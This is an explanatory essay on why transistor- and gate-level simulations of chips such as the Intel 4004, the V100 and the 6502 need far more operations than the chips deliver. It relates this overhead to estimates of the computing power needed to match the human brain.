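# Why simulating a computer costs far more than the computation it performs, and what this means for brain simulations

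## A computation, the machine that performs it, and a simulation of the machine

A program can simulate a computer, much as other programs simulate weather or traffic, by tracking the state of each part and calculating, step by step, how the parts change one another. This usually takes far more operations than the simulated computer performs for its user. The difference matters outside computer engineering because neuroscientists simulate neurons, and several authors have used the number of operations these simulations take to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain.

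Simulating the Busicom 141-PF, a desk calculator from the early 1970s, takes far longer than doing the same addition directly. Intel developed the 4004, the first complete general-purpose processor on a single chip, to run this calculator (Cass, 2018, *Chip Hall of Fame*). The calculator took about one second to add two numbers. A short program on a present-day computer adds them with a single instruction, in roughly a billionth of a second. *Gate-level emulation of an Intel 4004 in 4004 bytes of C* (Carlini, 2025) describes a program that instead simulates a circuit of about 200,000 logic gates, wired to behave like the 4004 and its companion chips. A logic gate is a small circuit that turns one, two or three binary inputs into one binary output. The program repeatedly computes the output of each gate in turn, while the simulated circuit runs the calculator's original software. It produces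 the same sum after roughly a minute.

The simulation is slower than a direct program because it works through the circuit gate by gate. Carlini lists 21 gates for adding two four-digit binary numbers: one brings in the carry, and each digit uses five, two for the digit of the sum and three for the next carry. A direct program does the same addition with one instruction. The simulation also has to run the rest of the circuit, which fetches instructions, holds memory and drives the printer. One tick of the simulated clock takes 16 passes over the gates, and one 4004 instruction takes 16 ticks, so recomputing every gate on every pass would take about 51 million gate evaluations per instruction. Carlini's program recomputes only the gates whose inputs have just changed. He says this makes it 100 to 500 times faster, which brings the simulated chip to a few hundred instructions per second.

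These figures describe Carlini's circuit, not Intel's. He designed it so that its description would compress into a very small program, and he used more gates than necessary wherever repetition made the description shorter. The real 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, the electrical switches from which engineers build gates. In *Complete Artwork, Schematics, and Simulator for Intel MCS-4 (4004 family) microprocessor chip-set*, Kintli extracted a netlist, a list of a circuit's components and their connections, from Intel's artwork and found 1,807 transistors among 2,308 components. He then wrote a simulator that treats each transistor as a switch.

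### Levels of description

Carlini's program and Kintli's simulate the same processor at different levels of description. A level of description is a choice of the parts and states used to describe a system. For a calculator, the parts might be numbers and sums, machine instructions, gates, transistors or, in principle, atoms. A simulator in *Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes* works with instructions and registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use. The calculator's processor cannot multiply, so the simulator computes 2 × 3 by repeated addition, as the hardware does, whereas a program written only to produce the answer would multiply once.

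A lower-level description of a machine includes details that make no difference one level up. When Kintli compared Intel's schematics with the artwork for the chip, he found gates whose inputs were in a different order and a piece of decoding logic that was implemented differently but was logically equivalent. A transistor-level simulation has to use one version or the other, although the calculator's user could never tell which.

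The right level of detail depends on the simulation's purpose. Kintli's work began with a request to check the schematics of a giant 4004 replica for the Intel Museum against the original artwork. That required simulating the chip's transistors, which would be unnecessary for someone who only wanted to add two numbers.

### Host, slowdown and overhead

The host is the computer on which a simulation runs. Slowdown is how many times longer the simulation takes than the real device. Overhead is the number of host operations needed to simulate the device for one second, divided by the number of operations the device itself delivers in that second. People often quote slowdown because a stopwatch is enough to measure it, but it mixes a fact about the simulation with a fact about the host:

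slowdown = overhead × (device operations per second ÷ host operations per second)

Suppose a hypothetical device performs 1,000 operations per second, and simulating each one takes a million operations on the host computer. Simulating one second of the device then takes a billion operations on any host. The table is for an idealized host that wastes no time and divides the work evenly among its processors.

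| Host | Host operations per second | Time for one simulated second | Slowdown | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slow processor | 10 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 1 million |
| One fast processor | 1 billion | 1 second | 1 | 1 million |
| 1,000 fast processors | 1 trillion | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 | 1 million |

On the last host, the simulation runs a thousand times faster than the device but is exactly as inefficient as before, so its speed alone doesn't show how much computation it requires.

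In the Busicom case, too, the slowdown is much smaller than the overhead. Carlini reports a slowdown of about 60. If his host performs three billion simple operations per second, a fair guess for one core of a modern processor, and the simulated chip executes 300 instructions per second, then each 4004 instruction takes around ten million host operations. Fifty years of progress in hardware account for the difference between this overhead and the slowdown.

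The size of the slowdown depends on which operation is timed. The 4004 ran at 740,000 clock ticks per second (Halfhill, 2006, *The Intel 4004's 35th Anniversary*) and needed eight ticks for a basic instruction, so it could execute about 92,000 instructions per second. That is hundreds of times the rate of Carlini's simulated chip, which needs 16 ticks per basic instruction. The smaller figure of 60 is the slowdown for a whole addition. It is probably smaller because the real calculator had to keep pace with a spinning print drum, while Carlini's program has no drum to wait for.

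Measuring overhead also requires a unit, and evaluating a gate is much less work than an addition. Most of the literature on brains uses FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses this unit and gives two machines for reference. The V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17. Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s are only one limit on what a computer can do. Memory and the speed at which data moves are often tighter limits in AI and brain modelling.

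### Neurons and two ways to model them

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (the dendrites) that receive most of its incoming signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries its outgoing signals.

The signals depend on a voltage across the cell's outer membrane. Pumps in the membrane maintain this voltage, around −70 millivolts at rest, by keeping the concentrations of ions (electrically charged atoms) different on the two sides. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when open. Incoming signals open some of these channels, which raises or lowers the voltage. If the voltage rises to a threshold, typically near −55 millivolts, another set of voltage-sensitive channels opens, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump,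 called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon.

The axon meets other neurons at synapses at its far end. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse lets calcium into the axon's tip, and the calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a gap of about 20 nanometres and cause ion channels on the receiving neuron to open, which shifts the voltage there, and the cycle starts again. Modellers often summarise the expected effect of one spike at one synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity in both neurons, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning. Neurons also communicate in other ways, including through direct electrical connections and chemicals that diffuse through the tissue.

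A point neuron model keeps very little of this. It treats the neuron as one unit with a few variables and no spatial extent. A common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, has one equation for the voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here I(t) is the total input current from all synapses, R converts current into voltage, and τ sets how quickly V returns to its resting value V_rest. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The model does not represent where on the dendrites a signal arrived.

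In a biophysically detailed model it does make a difference. The modeller cuts the neuron into many short compartments and gives each its own voltage. For compartment k, with electrical capacitance C_k:

C_k dV_k/dt = (current through the ion channels of k) + (current from neighbouring compartments) + (synaptic current into k)

The current through each type of channel depends on how many of those channels are open, which depends on the voltage, so each channel type adds at least one equation per compartment. Modeling a neuron with 100 compartments and ten channel types in each takes at least 1,100 equations, compared with one for the integrate-and-fire model. Some models fall between the two. They keep the ion-channel equations but leave out the neuron's shape.

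### Enough, required, performed

The question for the rest of the report is whether a machine needs as many FLOP/s to do what the brain does as it would need to simulate the brain in detail.

Carlini's simulation of the Busicom calculator needs perhaps ten million host operations per instruction, far more than anyone needs to add two small numbers. We know this overhead is large only because we know what the calculator computes. Overhead is the ratio of the operations a simulation uses to the operations the computation itself needs. For a brain, we can estimate the first number at a chosen level of detail, but we don't know the second. As Carlsmith points out, neuroscientists do not know what high-level task most neural circuits carry out, at least away from the senses and the muscles. If simulating a neuron takes many operations, nearly all of them might be overhead, or the neuron might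 really be doing a great deal of computation, and we can't tell which from the number of operations alone.

It also matters which claim about X someone is making, since three different ones pass under the same number.

Saying that X FLOP/s is enough means that a machine with that speed, given the right software, could perform the brain's tasks. A simulation that performed them on such a machine would prove it. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. If you can work out how many bricks do the job of that much steel, you may learn that 100,000 are enough. Even this modest claim needs support, because a simulation can use a lot of computation and still leave out something that matters. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that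 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

The claim that X is required is much stronger, because it rules out every method that needs less computation, including methods no one has thought of. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If Christiano is right, the amount of computation the brain's own method uses tells us something about the minimum. We would still have to estimate that amount from the method itself, not from a simulation of the brain's biology, because a neuron could compute very efficiently while a simulation of its ion channels needed far more computation than the neuron performs, as a simulation of a chip's transistors does.

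People also say that the brain "performs" X FLOP/s, as if it had a rating like a chip's. Carlsmith tests definitions of such a rating by applying them to a computer whose rating we already know, a check he credits to Christiano. For a V100, the result should be 10^14 FLOP/s. Defining the rating as "the FLOP/s needed to simulate the device at its lowest level" gives a far higher number if that level is the V100's transistors. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter summary, lists this kind of overestimate among the reasons why the brain might need fewer FLOP/s than models of its mechanisms suggest. Choosing a higher level doesn't fix the definition, because there are several. When a 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, runs *Donkey Kong*, it uses its transistors, its gates and its adder all at once, and Carlsmith sees no single answer to which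 of them a program must copy in order to play the game the way the 6502 does.

The definition Carlsmith finds promising measures a device by how many FLOP/s another computer would need to match it on any useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could make it do. For a V100 this gives 10^14 FLOP/s, since no programmer can get more FLOP/s out of the chip than it performs. Applying the definition to a brain requires first deciding what counts as programming it. Teaching a person through speech and reading is one candidate, but it is limited by how brains already learn. Directly changing the variables inside the cells would avoid that limit, but at some point it would turn the brain into a different device. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to specify that point with reasonable precision, though he does not try.

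## Theory: where the extra cost comes from

### A bit is a summary of a voltage

A computer's circuits carry voltages, which its user reads as numbers. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual rule, in which a high voltage on a wire represents 1 and a low voltage represents 0. Many voltages therefore represent the same bit. If a wire can carry anything from 0 to 5 volts and we can measure it to the nearest millivolt, it has about 5,000 distinguishable states, which the rule reduces to two. Thirty-two such wires, holding one 32-bit number, have about 10^118 possible voltage patterns but can represent only about 4 billion numbers, so on average more than 10^108 patterns represent the same number. A program that simulates the voltages has to pick one of these patterns and follow it, although the user would get the same answer from any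 of the others.

Horsman and colleagues use rules of this kind to decide when a physical object is computing. In their example, a machine adds the binary numbers 01 and 10. The user sets the voltages in two registers to represent the numbers, the hardware changes its voltages according to the laws of physics, and the user reads the final voltages as a number. If the machine works, that number is 11, the same answer the user would get by adding on paper. The machine is useful because the user can rely on the physics instead of doing the addition by hand. This requires a well-tested theory of the device and a known way of converting numbers to voltages and back.

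Horsman and colleagues reject the idea that every physical event is a computation, because calling something a computation would then give us no information about any particular object. They also note that interpreting the same final state with a different rule can give a different computation. So the number of operations a device delivers depends partly on how people use it.

### When a simulation can leave out the detail

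Write x for the full physical state of a device, with every voltage in it, and step(x) for its state a moment later. Write f(x) for the summary, here the bits, and "rule" for a procedure that works on summaries alone, such as binary addition. A simulation can leave out the detail if, for every state x that the device can be in,

f(step(x)) = rule(f(x))

The left side of the equation gives the summary after the device steps forward, and the right side gives the result of summarising first and then applying the rule. If the two always agree, a program can summarise once at the start and work with summaries from then on. This introduces no error, however long the program runs, because the equation holds at every step.

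The equation can easily fail. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 volts and a device outputs its input voltage minus 0.1 volts. Inputs of 2.55 and 4.90 volts both count as 1, but the outputs are 2.45 and 4.80 volts, which count as 0 and 1. No rule that uses only bits can predict the output bit, so a simulation of this device would have to track the voltage.

Horsman and colleagues point out that an experimental prediction only has to come within some tolerance of the result, and that this tolerance can be looser for an undergraduate exercise than for a search for the Higgs boson. Agreement can be exact for bits, but it is usually only approximate for a summary that varies continuously, and small errors may build up from one step to the next.

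Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend the condition to systems that are partly random and that nobody designed. They start from a line of code, c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b and on nothing else about the hardware. In general, let X be a detailed process and Z a summary of it. Z is informationally closed if the detailed history of X predicts the future of Z no better than Z's own history does:

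I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. Z is causally closed if grouping the histories of X by what they imply for Z's future gives the same groups as doing this with the histories of Z. Every difference that matters to Z's future is then already visible in Z, so someone can control Z without checking the microscopic details. *Emergence*, a review article, gives the example of changing a program's code, which reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons are doing (*Emergence* (2025)). Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent.

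Computational closure is a weaker property than informational closure. If we group the histories of a process by the futures they predict, the groups are the states of the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as its full history can. Rosas and colleagues call this machine an ε-machine. A summary is computationally closed if its ε-machine is itself a summary of the ε-machine of the detailed process. We then get the same result whether we build the machine and summarise it, or summarise the data and build the machine from that. Every informationally closed summary of the current state is computationally closed, but some computationally closed summaries leave out detail that would have improved the prediction. These can also fail when the system departs from its usual statistical behaviour, so informational closure is the safer property to rely on when replacing a detailed simulation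 with one that needs less computation.

A system can have many closed levels at once. In a chip, the bits, the registers and the instructions can all qualify. A summary that assigns the number 1 to every state also qualifies because it is perfectly predictable, but it is useless. Closure shows that a level can run on its own, but someone still has to decide which level matters. Closed levels are also hard to find without the design, because the number of possible groupings grows quickly. There are 52 ways to sort five states into groups and 115,975 ways to sort ten. Experiments will have to determine whether brains have such levels above their biochemistry.

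### How chips meet the condition

Engineers design chips so that the equation holds for bits. A lecture from MIT (2023) explains why a single limit for each bit isn't enough. A device sends a voltage just below the limit for a valid 0, noise on the wire raises it slightly, and the next device receives a voltage that counts as neither 0 nor 1. The remedy is to hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs. For an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The digital abstraction* (2009) states the requirement as two inequalities:

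if V_in ≤ V_IL, then V_out ≥ V_OH

if V_in ≥ V_IH, then V_out ≤ V_OL

Suppose that outputs must be below 0.5 volts (V_OL) or above 4.5 (V_OH), while inputs count as 0 up to 1.5 volts (V_IL) and as 1 from 3.5 volts (V_IH). A signal can then pick up a volt of noise, the noise margin, without changing the bit. An inverter that receives 1.4 volts still puts out more than 4.5, so it doesn't pass the noise on. Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Circuits and Electronics*, call the requirement that valid inputs produce valid outputs the static discipline. For a single gate, this is the equation above. Any input that counts as 0 produces an output that counts as 1, whatever the exact input voltage.

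The inequalities apply once the voltages have settled. While a gate is switching, its output passes through the range that counts as neither 0 nor 1, and signals on different paths through the circuit arrive at different times. An adder can briefly show a wrong sum because a carry hasn't reached the last digit. Most chips handle this with a clock. Their registers copy new values only when the clock ticks, and designers leave enough time between ticks for the slowest path to settle. The rule for bits then only has to be right from one tick to the next. If an outside signal changes just as a register copies it, the register can hang between 0 and 1 for a while. Designers can make this very rare but can't rule it out.

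The philosopher Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that digital computers achieve their speed and reliability by ignoring many dimensions of what is physically happening. A simulation of the physics has to include those dimensions. For a chip that ticks a billion times per second, it has to track the voltages throughout each nanosecond, while the state visible to the user changes at most once in that time.

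### The cost as a product

Four numbers determine how many operations the host needs to simulate one second of a device:

cost = N × s × k × r

N is the number of parts, s the number of time steps per simulated second, and k the number of operations needed to update one part once. The last factor, r, is the number of times the program has to repeat the update within a step. It needs repetitions when parts affect one another within the same step, because a change in one may make the values it has just calculated for the others wrong. Dividing by D, the device's own operations per second, gives the overhead:

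overhead = (N × s × k × r) / D

The 51 million gate evaluations per instruction in Carlini's circuit are the product of gates, ticks and passes. Simulating at a lower level usually raises several of these factors at once. For instance, there are more transistors than gates, and calculating a voltage takes more operations than working out whether a switch is open. Calculating voltages also requires shorter time steps, because they change between ticks.

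The overhead also depends on how the device computes. Adding two eight-digit binary numbers with an adder like Carlini's would take 41 gates. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who points out that an analog circuit can do it with one wire, because currents flowing into the same wire add up. If the simulation only has to give the total current, it needs just one addition, and there is no overhead. A device can therefore compute entirely through its physics and still take little computation to simulate, if the quantity its physics adds up is the one the user wants.

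### A graphics chip simulated by graphics chips

Carlsmith applies the product to the V100, his reference graphics processor. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. He budgets one floating-point operation per transistor per tick and no repetitions:

2 × 10^10 × 10^9 × 1 × 1 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Dividing by the chip's rating of 10^14 FLOP/s gives an overhead of 200,000. If every host chip worked at its full rating, simulating one V100 in real time would take 200,000 V100s, which would cost about $2 billion at the price Carlsmith gives. A single V100 would take more than two days to simulate one second of its own operation.

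The clock speed doesn't affect this result, since it multiplies both the computation needed for the simulation and the number of operations the chip performs. At 10^14 FLOP/s and 10^9 ticks per second, the chip performs 100,000 floating-point operations per tick and has 200,000 transistors for each of those operations.

The rating depends on which arithmetic we count. *Nvidia Details Volta GV100 GPU, Tesla V100 Accelerator* (Forrest) lists 21.1 billion transistors, a top clock speed of 1.455 billion ticks per second, and three ratings. The highest is for the tensor units, which multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers for machine learning. The other two are for ordinary arithmetic on 32-bit numbers (single precision) and 64-bit numbers (double precision). The table still uses Carlsmith's budget of one operation per transistor per tick.

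| Arithmetic counted | FLOP/s delivered | Operations per tick | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 120 trillion | 82,000 | 260,000 |
| Single precision | 15 trillion | 10,000 | 2 million |
| Double precision | 7.5 trillion | 5,200 | 4 million |

Carlsmith's 10^14 is close to the tensor figure, which gives the smallest overhead. It is also a peak rate, and the overhead doubles for a program that reaches only half of it. The choice of arithmetic also matters for the host, because following signals through an irregular network of switches isn't the kind of matrix multiplication that tensor units do. If the host chips ran the simulation at their single-precision speed, simulating one V100 in real time would take about two million of them.

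One operation per transistor per tick could be an overestimate. Many transistors do nothing useful on a given tick, and a program can save work by updating only the parts whose inputs have changed, as Carlini's does. According to HEXUS, a technology site, the V100 has separate units for single-precision, double-precision, whole-number and tensor arithmetic, and uses only 80 of the 84 processor blocks in the full design. A program that keeps the tensor units busy leaves many of the others idle. If one transistor in a hundred changed per tick, and tracking the changes took no computation, the overhead would fall from 200,000 to 2,000. Treating a transistor as a switch also doesn't require floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit instruction can in principle update 32 on-off values at once, although arranging an irregular circuit to allow this is hard.

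The budget could also be far too small. A signal passes through many gates between ticks, so the program has to update them in the right order or make several passes. The transistor count also leaves out the 16 gigabytes of memory packaged with the processor, which hold about 130 billion bits, each in a cell with its own transistor, though nearly all the bits stay the same between ticks. Calculating voltages would take much more computation. With a time step of a trillionth of a second, 100 operations per transistor and three repetitions per step (round numbers chosen for illustration), the simulation would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP/s, an overhead of 60 billion.

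Under these assumptions, the overhead could be a factor of less than a hundred if every saving worked perfectly, or it could be in the tens of billions. Carlsmith's figure is a rough estimate for one level of description. Measured simulations of an older chip, the 6502, are better evidence of how much computation such a simulation takes in practice. His main point is that he doesn't see how someone with only the parts list could correct 2 × 10^19 to 10^14, and this doesn't depend on the exact factor.

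### How the cost grows with the device

Theorists have mostly asked how fast the cost of a simulation grows as the simulated system gets larger. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) proposed that the number of computer elements should grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time they simulate. This rules out simulations that need an exponentially larger computer when the system doubles in size. In *The Complexity of Analog Computation*, Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson (1986) allowed faster growth. Their Strong Church's Thesis is the conjecture that a digital computer can simulate any finite analog computer in time that grows at most polynomially with the resources the analog computer uses, including its size, energy, running time and the largest values its physical quantities reach.

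They proved this for devices that obey a well-behaved differential equation, dy/dt = g(y, t), where y is a list of physical quantities such as voltages. The proof uses Euler's method, which divides the running time T into M equal steps and treats the rate of change as constant during each one. Let R be the largest second derivative of y, so that R is high if the rates of change themselves change quickly. Let λ limit how fast two nearby states can move apart. Leaving out rounding, the error at the end is at most

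(T/M) × R × (e^(λT) − 1) / 2λ

To keep the error below ε, the precision with which we read the answer, the program needs about

M = T × R × (e^(λT) − 1) / 2λε

steps. Doubling R doubles the number of steps, and so does halving ε, so the cost is polynomial in R and 1/ε.

The formula also contains an exponential, e^(λT), which can make the number of steps enormous. The theorem still holds because Vergis and colleagues keep T fixed and allow λ to grow only as the logarithm of the problem's size. With R = 1, T = 1 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 860 steps if λ is 1, 1.1 million if λ is 10 and 12 billion if λ is 20. These are worst-case figures. In many circuits the voltages settle, so errors shrink, and there are better methods than Euler's. The theorem shows that this kind of simulation is possible with a polynomial amount of computation, but it is a poor guide to how much a particular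 simulation will need.

The work a simulation takes is polynomial if it stays below c × n^p, where n is the size of the system and c and p are fixed numbers of any size. In Carlsmith's example, simulating two V100s takes twice as much work as simulating one, so the simulation satisfies even Feynman's strict rule, although c is 200,000. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors because they want to know what happens as n grows without limit. But when simulating a particular chip or brain, the constant factor may account for most of the work.

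The power p can also make simulating a device take far more steps than solving the same problem directly. Vergis and colleagues describe an analog machine that finds out whether a network contains a path between two points. It has a wire for each link, and the user applies a voltage between the points and checks whether a current flows. They estimate that the current settles in a time at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of wires. A simulation that updates every wire at each fixed time step could therefore need a number of updates proportional to about the fifth power. For 100 wires, leaving out constant factors, that is 10^10 updates. A program that searched the network for a path would also take polynomial time, but it would look at each wire at most twice, or 200 times in all.

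Quantum systems are harder to simulate. Feynman considers particles that can each be at any of a number of points. A full description needs a number for every possible arrangement of the particles. With 100 points, 10 particles have 10^20 arrangements and 20 particles have 10^40, so doubling the particles squares the amount the computer has to store. For ordinary randomness, the computer can avoid storing all these numbers by making random choices with the right odds, and we can run it many times, as we would repeat an experiment. But in quantum mechanics, the quantities that take the place of probabilities are sometimes negative, and Feynman knew of no way to imitate those with random choices on an ordinary computer. He suggested building computers out of quantum parts instead.

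Vergis and colleagues left quantum devices out of their theorem. Most computer scientists expect that no method on an ordinary computer can avoid this exponential growth for quantum systems in general, but nobody has proved it. Transistors also depend on quantum mechanics, but a circuit simulator doesn't have to track the joint state of all the electrons. For each transistor, it calculates the current from the voltages, using an equation that engineers have fitted to measurements.

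## Measured runs: the 6502 microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor

### From photographs to a netlist

The 6502 is an 8-bit processor with about 3,500 transistors, and it ran at one to two million clock ticks per second (1 to 2 MHz). The Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 all used versions of it. In 2010, Greg James, Brian Silverman and Barry Silverman of the Visual6502 project published a program that simulates the chip in a web browser, transistor by transistor. Other programmers rewrote the program to make it faster, so we have measured speeds for the same circuit on several hosts. Neuroscientists have also used the simulated chip to test their analysis methods.

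The project's members opened the chip's package, photographed the layers at high resolution and traced the shapes of the metal, polysilicon and doped silicon, all of which conduct. As NESdev's *Visual circuit tutorial* explains, a transistor forms where polysilicon lies between two areas of doped silicon. Current can pass between those areas only while the polysilicon is at a high voltage. The shapes therefore show where the transistors are and which wires they connect.

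The resulting netlist has 1,704 wires (Wojtowicz, 2015, *Visualizing CPU Microarchitecture*). Each transistor has one line with three wire numbers. The line for transistor t24 lists 710, 1495 and 348, which means that t24 connects wires 1495 and 348 while wire 710 is high. The lines don't identify which transistors form a register or an adder. According to NESdev's *6502*, a page from the project's wiki, the project first ran the chip inside a simulated Atari, where the picture on its screen gave a clue to whether the netlist was right.

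### The switch-level algorithm

The simulator treats each transistor as a switch that is on while its control wire is high. (Engineers call this wire the transistor's gate, which is a different thing from a logic gate.) Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, sets out the steps for half a clock tick:

1. The program switches the clock wire from low to high, or from high to low, and puts the wires this may affect on a list.
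2. It takes a wire from the list and finds every wire it can reach from there through transistors that are on. These wires form a group, which behaves electrically like a single wire.
3. It gives the whole group one value. A group that touches ground is low. Otherwise, a group that touches the power supply is high, and so is one that contains a pull-up, a weak permanent connection to power.
4. For each wire whose value has just changed, it switches the transistors that the wire controls. When a transistor turns on, the program puts one of the two wires it connects on a new list. When a transistor turns off, both wires go on the new list, because they may now belong to different groups.
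5. At the end of the list, it starts on the new one. It stops when the new list is empty.

Memory is outside the simulated circuit. The program reads the address on the chip's pins, looks up the byte in an ordinary array, puts it on the data pins and runs the steps again.

A group of wires that touches neither ground nor power and has no pull-up is floating. On a real chip, it holds its charge for a while. *Pruning the Unchangeable* (Li, 2026) describes a simulator that gives a floating group the previous value of the wire with the most connections. The netlist doesn't record capacitance, the amount of charge a wire can hold at a given voltage, so the simulator uses the number of connections in its place.

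Li shows how this rule produces memory. In an inverter, the output wire has a pull-up and a transistor to ground, and the input controls the transistor. When the input is high, the output's group includes ground, so the output is low. When the input is low, the pull-up makes the output high. A second transistor, controlled by the clock, connects the output to a storage wire. If the input is high and the storage wire holds a 1, the storage wire joins the output's group and becomes 0 when the clock goes high. When the clock goes low, the storage wire floats and stays at 0 until the clock goes high again, even if the input changes. The program has stored a bit, although none of its code defines storage or the operation NOT.

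When the clock went low, the program also had to check the storage wire, although that check couldn't have changed anything. In Li's simulation of a whole games console, 80% of the checks change no values.

The steps have to repeat because a chip contains feedback loops, in which a wire's value depends on itself through other wires. Wojtowicz found that the 6502 needs 10 to 18 passes per half tick to settle. By his counts, the program evaluates about 540 groups of wires per full tick, most with one to three wires. Checking all 1,704 wires on every pass would take nearly 50,000 checks per tick, so following only the changes reduces the work roughly 90-fold. The program still evaluates about five times as many wires as change.

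### Speeds from 2010 to 2020

The table compares the simulations with a real 6502 at 1 MHz. The figures up to 2011 come from NESdev, and those for the Java version come from Wojtowicz. Steil reports the speeds of his own heavily optimized C simulation in *perfect6502*.

| Simulation | Year | Clock ticks per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript in a browser, with animation | 2010 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
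| Python, with faster graphics | 2010 | 55 | 18,000 |
| First C version | 2010 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| JavaScript, without animation | 2011 | 250 | 4,000 |
| Circuit description run in Verilator | 2011 | 4,000 | 250 |
| perfect6502 | 2014 | 6,700 | 150 |
| Java, before and after optimization | 2015 | 900 and 3,200 | 1,100 and 310 |
| perfect6502 | 2020 | 33,000 | 30 |

The first row is a poor measure of how much computation the simulation needs, because the browser spent much of its time drawing the chip. Steil and collaborators finished the first C version about a week after the browser release. It did not draw the chip, and it printed the Commodore 64's opening message in about ten seconds, though it skipped the memory test.

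The overhead also depends on how well the simulator is written. Wojtowicz measured both Java versions on the same PC with the same netlist. In the second version, he replaced recursive calls and flexible lists with loops and fixed arrays, and removed unnecessary work. It produced identical results about 3.5 times faster, so the first version's overhead was about 3.5 times larger.

Steil attributes the fivefold gain between 2014 and 2020 to faster processors, but he also turned on optimizations for 64-bit machines in the same update, which may account for part of the gain. Li later ran perfect6502 on a Ryzen 7 3700X desktop processor and got about 29,000 steps per second. This nearly matches Steil's figure if a step is a full tick, but if a step is half a tick, as elsewhere in Li's comparison, the simulation ran at about 1/70 of real speed.

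### The same design on an FPGA

Peter Monta reached full speed by using an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip containing many small logic circuits that its owner can connect in any pattern. Starting in December 2010, he converted most of the netlist into logic gates and storage elements, and represented the voltages in the rest with six-bit numbers. On an FPGA with a clock of about 50 MHz, the result simulates a 6502 at 1 MHz or slightly faster. Within about six weeks, it was running *Space Invaders* in an original Atari 2600, in place of the console's own processor.

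The FPGA has about 50 ticks of its own for each simulated tick. In that time, an ordinary processor with a 50 MHz clock would have to process about 540 groups one after another. The FPGA can do it because its circuits all work at once. Wojtowicz puts the 6502 at about 1,400 logic gates. If each gate had its own circuit, the FPGA would make 70,000 gate updates in those 50 ticks.

The Verilator row in the table also uses Monta's design. Verilator turns a circuit description into a program for an ordinary computer, where the design ran at 4,000 ticks per second, 250 times slower than on the FPGA. Both runs used the same description of the 6502, so the difference comes from the hosts.

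### What counts as an operation of the 6502?

Comparing clock rates gives one estimate of the overhead. A 3 GHz host that simulates 1,000 ticks per second uses three million of its own ticks for each simulated tick. Carlsmith also compared clock rates and got about a million.

NESdev's description of the first C version implies a much higher overhead. The simulation was a thousand times slower than a real 6502, even though it ran on a computer that was "perhaps two million times faster". Multiplying the two gives an overhead of about two billion.

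NESdev doesn't say where the two million comes from. Floating-point arithmetic is a plausible explanation, since the ratio of the clock rates was only about 3,000 for a PC of that time. The 6502 has no floating-point circuits and can't even multiply whole numbers in a single instruction, so programmers have to write each floating-point operation as a long series of simpler ones. If one floating-point operation takes 1,000 ticks, a round figure, the 6502 performs 1,000 per second. A computer two million times faster would perform two billion per second, which is reasonable for one core of a PC in 2010.

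The next table measures the same two simulations in three units. It assumes hosts with clocks of 3 GHz in 2010 and 4 GHz in 2020, each executing two instructions per tick. Li measured slightly more than two for his own simulator. Under these assumptions, simulating one second of the 6502's operation took six trillion host instructions in 2010 and 240 billion in 2020. The table also assumes that a 6502 instruction takes four ticks, though the actual number ranges from two to six or more.

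| Operation counted | 6502 operations per second | Overhead, first C version (2010) | Overhead, perfect6502 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock tick | 1,000,000 | 6 million | 240,000 |
| Instruction | 250,000 | 24 million | 960,000 |
| Floating-point operation | 1,000 | 6 billion | 240 million |

Measuring the overhead per floating-point operation instead of per tick multiplies it by 1,000, which accounts for most of the difference between Carlsmith's figure and NESdev's. The last row uses FLOP/s, as the literature on brains does, but it understates the 6502's usefulness because the chip is very bad at floating-point arithmetic. Someone who used the chip for word processing or games got far more than 1,000 useful operations per second out of it.

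FLOP/s is also a poor measure of the host's work, because the simulator spends its time looking up which wires connect to which, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Li found that this kind of work ran about 11 times slower on a graphics processor than on a single CPU core, although graphics processors have far higher FLOP/s ratings.

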